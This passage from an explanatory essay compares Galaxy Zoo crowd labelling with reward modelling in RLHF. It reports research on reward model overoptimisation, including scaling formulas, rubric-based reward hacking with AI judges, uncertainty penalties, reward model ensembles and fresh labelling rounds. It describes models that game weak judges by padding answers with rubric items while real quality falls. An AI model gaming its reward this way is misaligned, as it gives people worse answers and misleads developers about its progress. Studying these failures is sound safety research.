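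As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. This is overoptimisation. To describe the curves, the researchers used the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's probabilities for different responses have moved from their starting values. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold scores follow

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
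- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly errors cancel them out. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

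Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not. In this experiment, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

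The labels in this experiment were cleaner than any crowd could supply. The winner was always the response with the higher gold score, so there was no sampling noise or annotator carelessness, but overoptimisation still happened. Forty votes per pair would bring real labels closer to this standard, but would not prevent the gold score from falling. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. Shared biases, such as annotators choosing responses that only look good, would add to the effect that Gao and colleagues measured.

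*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that later research has often taken the reward model as given, without studying how far a developer can safely train on a particular amount of preference data.

### Errors among the best responses

Galaxy Zoo tests its networks on a random sample of galaxies, which is the right test for a catalogue. For a reward model, average accuracy can be misleading, because training concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward model that reverses the ranking of the worst responses with one that reverses the ranking of the best. Errors among the best responses appear harmless while the language model is close to its starting point, but the language model's win rate collapses as it moves further away. According to the paper, a reward model that ranks good responses correctly can guide training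 effectively, even if it makes mistakes about bad ones. A developer with a limited number of votes should therefore use many of them to compare good responses with each other.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific rubrics, using either a weak or a strong AI judge to decide which requirements each response met. Three more capable models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions.

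Before training, the weak judge agreed with this panel on 83 per cent of the medical requirements. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the requirements that the judge had newly marked as met. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The model's score on HealthBench, the clinical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

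With the strong judge, 15 to 21 per cent of new medical credits were wrong, a share that showed no upward trend, and the HealthBench score kept improving. But when the panel compared responses without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent of medical prompts, whereas with the rubric it preferred the trained model's on 85.8 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses had become more complete (up 1.07) but less accurate (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91).

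The rubrics probably explain part of this. About 90 per cent of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric can list what a good answer contains, but not every way an answer might go wrong. Narrow questions make each judgement easier, as they do for galaxies, but the language model can also learn from them exactly what to add. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and AI judges made all the comparisons, so people might not dislike the longer answers as much.

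### Predicting uncertainty

For one Galaxy Zoo catalogue, the network predicted a range for each vote fraction instead of a single number. A reward model that did the same could give less reward where it was unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this. If the possible scores of a response follow a bell curve, the cautious reward is

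reward = mean − variance / (2β)

β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point, and is unrelated to the β in the gold score formulas. If β is 0.5, the reward is the mean minus the variance. A familiar kind of response with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 then gets 1.75, while a strange one with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 gets 1.06, so training favours the familiar one. The formula subtracts more for uncertainty when the penalty for moving away is weaker.

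The variance has to measure the reward model's uncertainty about the response, not how much people disagree about it. Otherwise training would avoid every answer that divides people, however well the reward model predicted the split. A standard reward model gives no measure of its uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues add that labels recording only the winner make this problem worse, so keeping the split of the votes should help.

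Their paper has no experiments, and few recent tests include training a language model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that its method identified reliable scores better than earlier methods in three preference datasets, but leaves broader tests in live training to future work. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods and omits such training so that other influences don't obscure the quality of the estimates. This is reasonable, but the estimates matter most for responses unlike the labelled ones. The Galaxy Zoo team likewise checked its network's ranges on galaxies that volunteers had classified.

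### Pooling several networks

Walmsley, Smith and colleagues made their early Galaxy Zoo predictions less overconfident by averaging 30 versions of a network. Averaging reward models should also reduce their errors, if the errors differ. In the best-of-100 example, averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to 2.3. If all the models shared half of the error variance, averaging five would raise it only to 2.0, and no number of models would raise it above 2.05.

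Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with 25 reward models for each task and size. They built five base models that differed only in the random numbers used in their initial training, then trained five reward models from each. On ordinary test data, the accuracies of models of the same size were typically within about a percentage point of each other. But when two reward models from different base models were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Their scores diverged further after reinforcement learning.

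Pools of five reward models worked better than single ones, especially when each came from a different base model. Some errors survived because all five models made them. Language models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those rewarded for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. All the reward models for a task had learned from the same human preferences or labels, so pooling could not remove a bias in that data.

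*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with several AI evaluators. The evaluators' combined reward kept rising late in training while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Adding evaluators, like adding volunteers, does not remove a bias they share.

Small pools also measure uncertainty poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance estimated from five reward models has a typical error of about 71 per cent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a form of pooling for rubrics in which each training step uses a random subset of the requirements. This takes no extra calls to the judge, but it can't add a requirement that the rubric lacks.

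### Collecting fresh labels

Galaxy Zoo collects new votes when a new telescope produces different images. A developer can do the same during training, by asking people to judge the language model's latest responses and then updating the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with fresh labels for each, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. The term with α does not change, so fresh labels would not reduce the simple selection of noise in the best-of-100 example.

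In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the larger model's score, called the gold score, fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

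Keeping all the earlier labels worked better than using only the newest, which supports Galaxy Zoo's practice of training on votes from every campaign. Restarting each round from the original language model was also safest. Models that continued from an overoptimised version often did not recover, even with a better reward model, so developers need to notice overoptimisation early. Fresh judgements can reveal it, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They let the language model see the rubric while it wrote, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while nothing in the weak judges' scores indicated that training should stop.

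Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested fresh labels on newer models. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research on AI alignment. A stronger Claude model played the expert, whose judgements were supposed to be scarce, and a copy of the model in training acted as the everyday judge. The researchers measured how much of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores each method achieved:

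| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday judge never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Judge's instructions updated | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge retrained on the expert's written feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Without updates, overoptimisation began within a few hundred steps, and the figures in the first row are for a developer who stopped just before it. Rewriting the judge's instructions did little after the first round, while retraining continued to help. Ye and Benton also tried having the expert give feedback on the responses that the judge was least sure about, or on those where judge and expert disagreed most. Neither way of choosing responses improved the judge's instructions more than choosing at random. Similarly,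 active learning brought Galaxy Zoo no measurable gain on the live website.

The kind of feedback mattered more. When the researchers trained a judge on the expert's numerical scores alone, fresh labels restored its accuracy each time, but overoptimisation returned within 200 steps. This judge also gave its scores without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice, so the comparison is not quite clean. Like the expert's scores, Galaxy Zoo clicks and typical preference labels come without reasons. Developers using such votes might need a new batch every couple of hundred steps, and Galaxy Zoo volunteers took at least a week over each batch in active learning.
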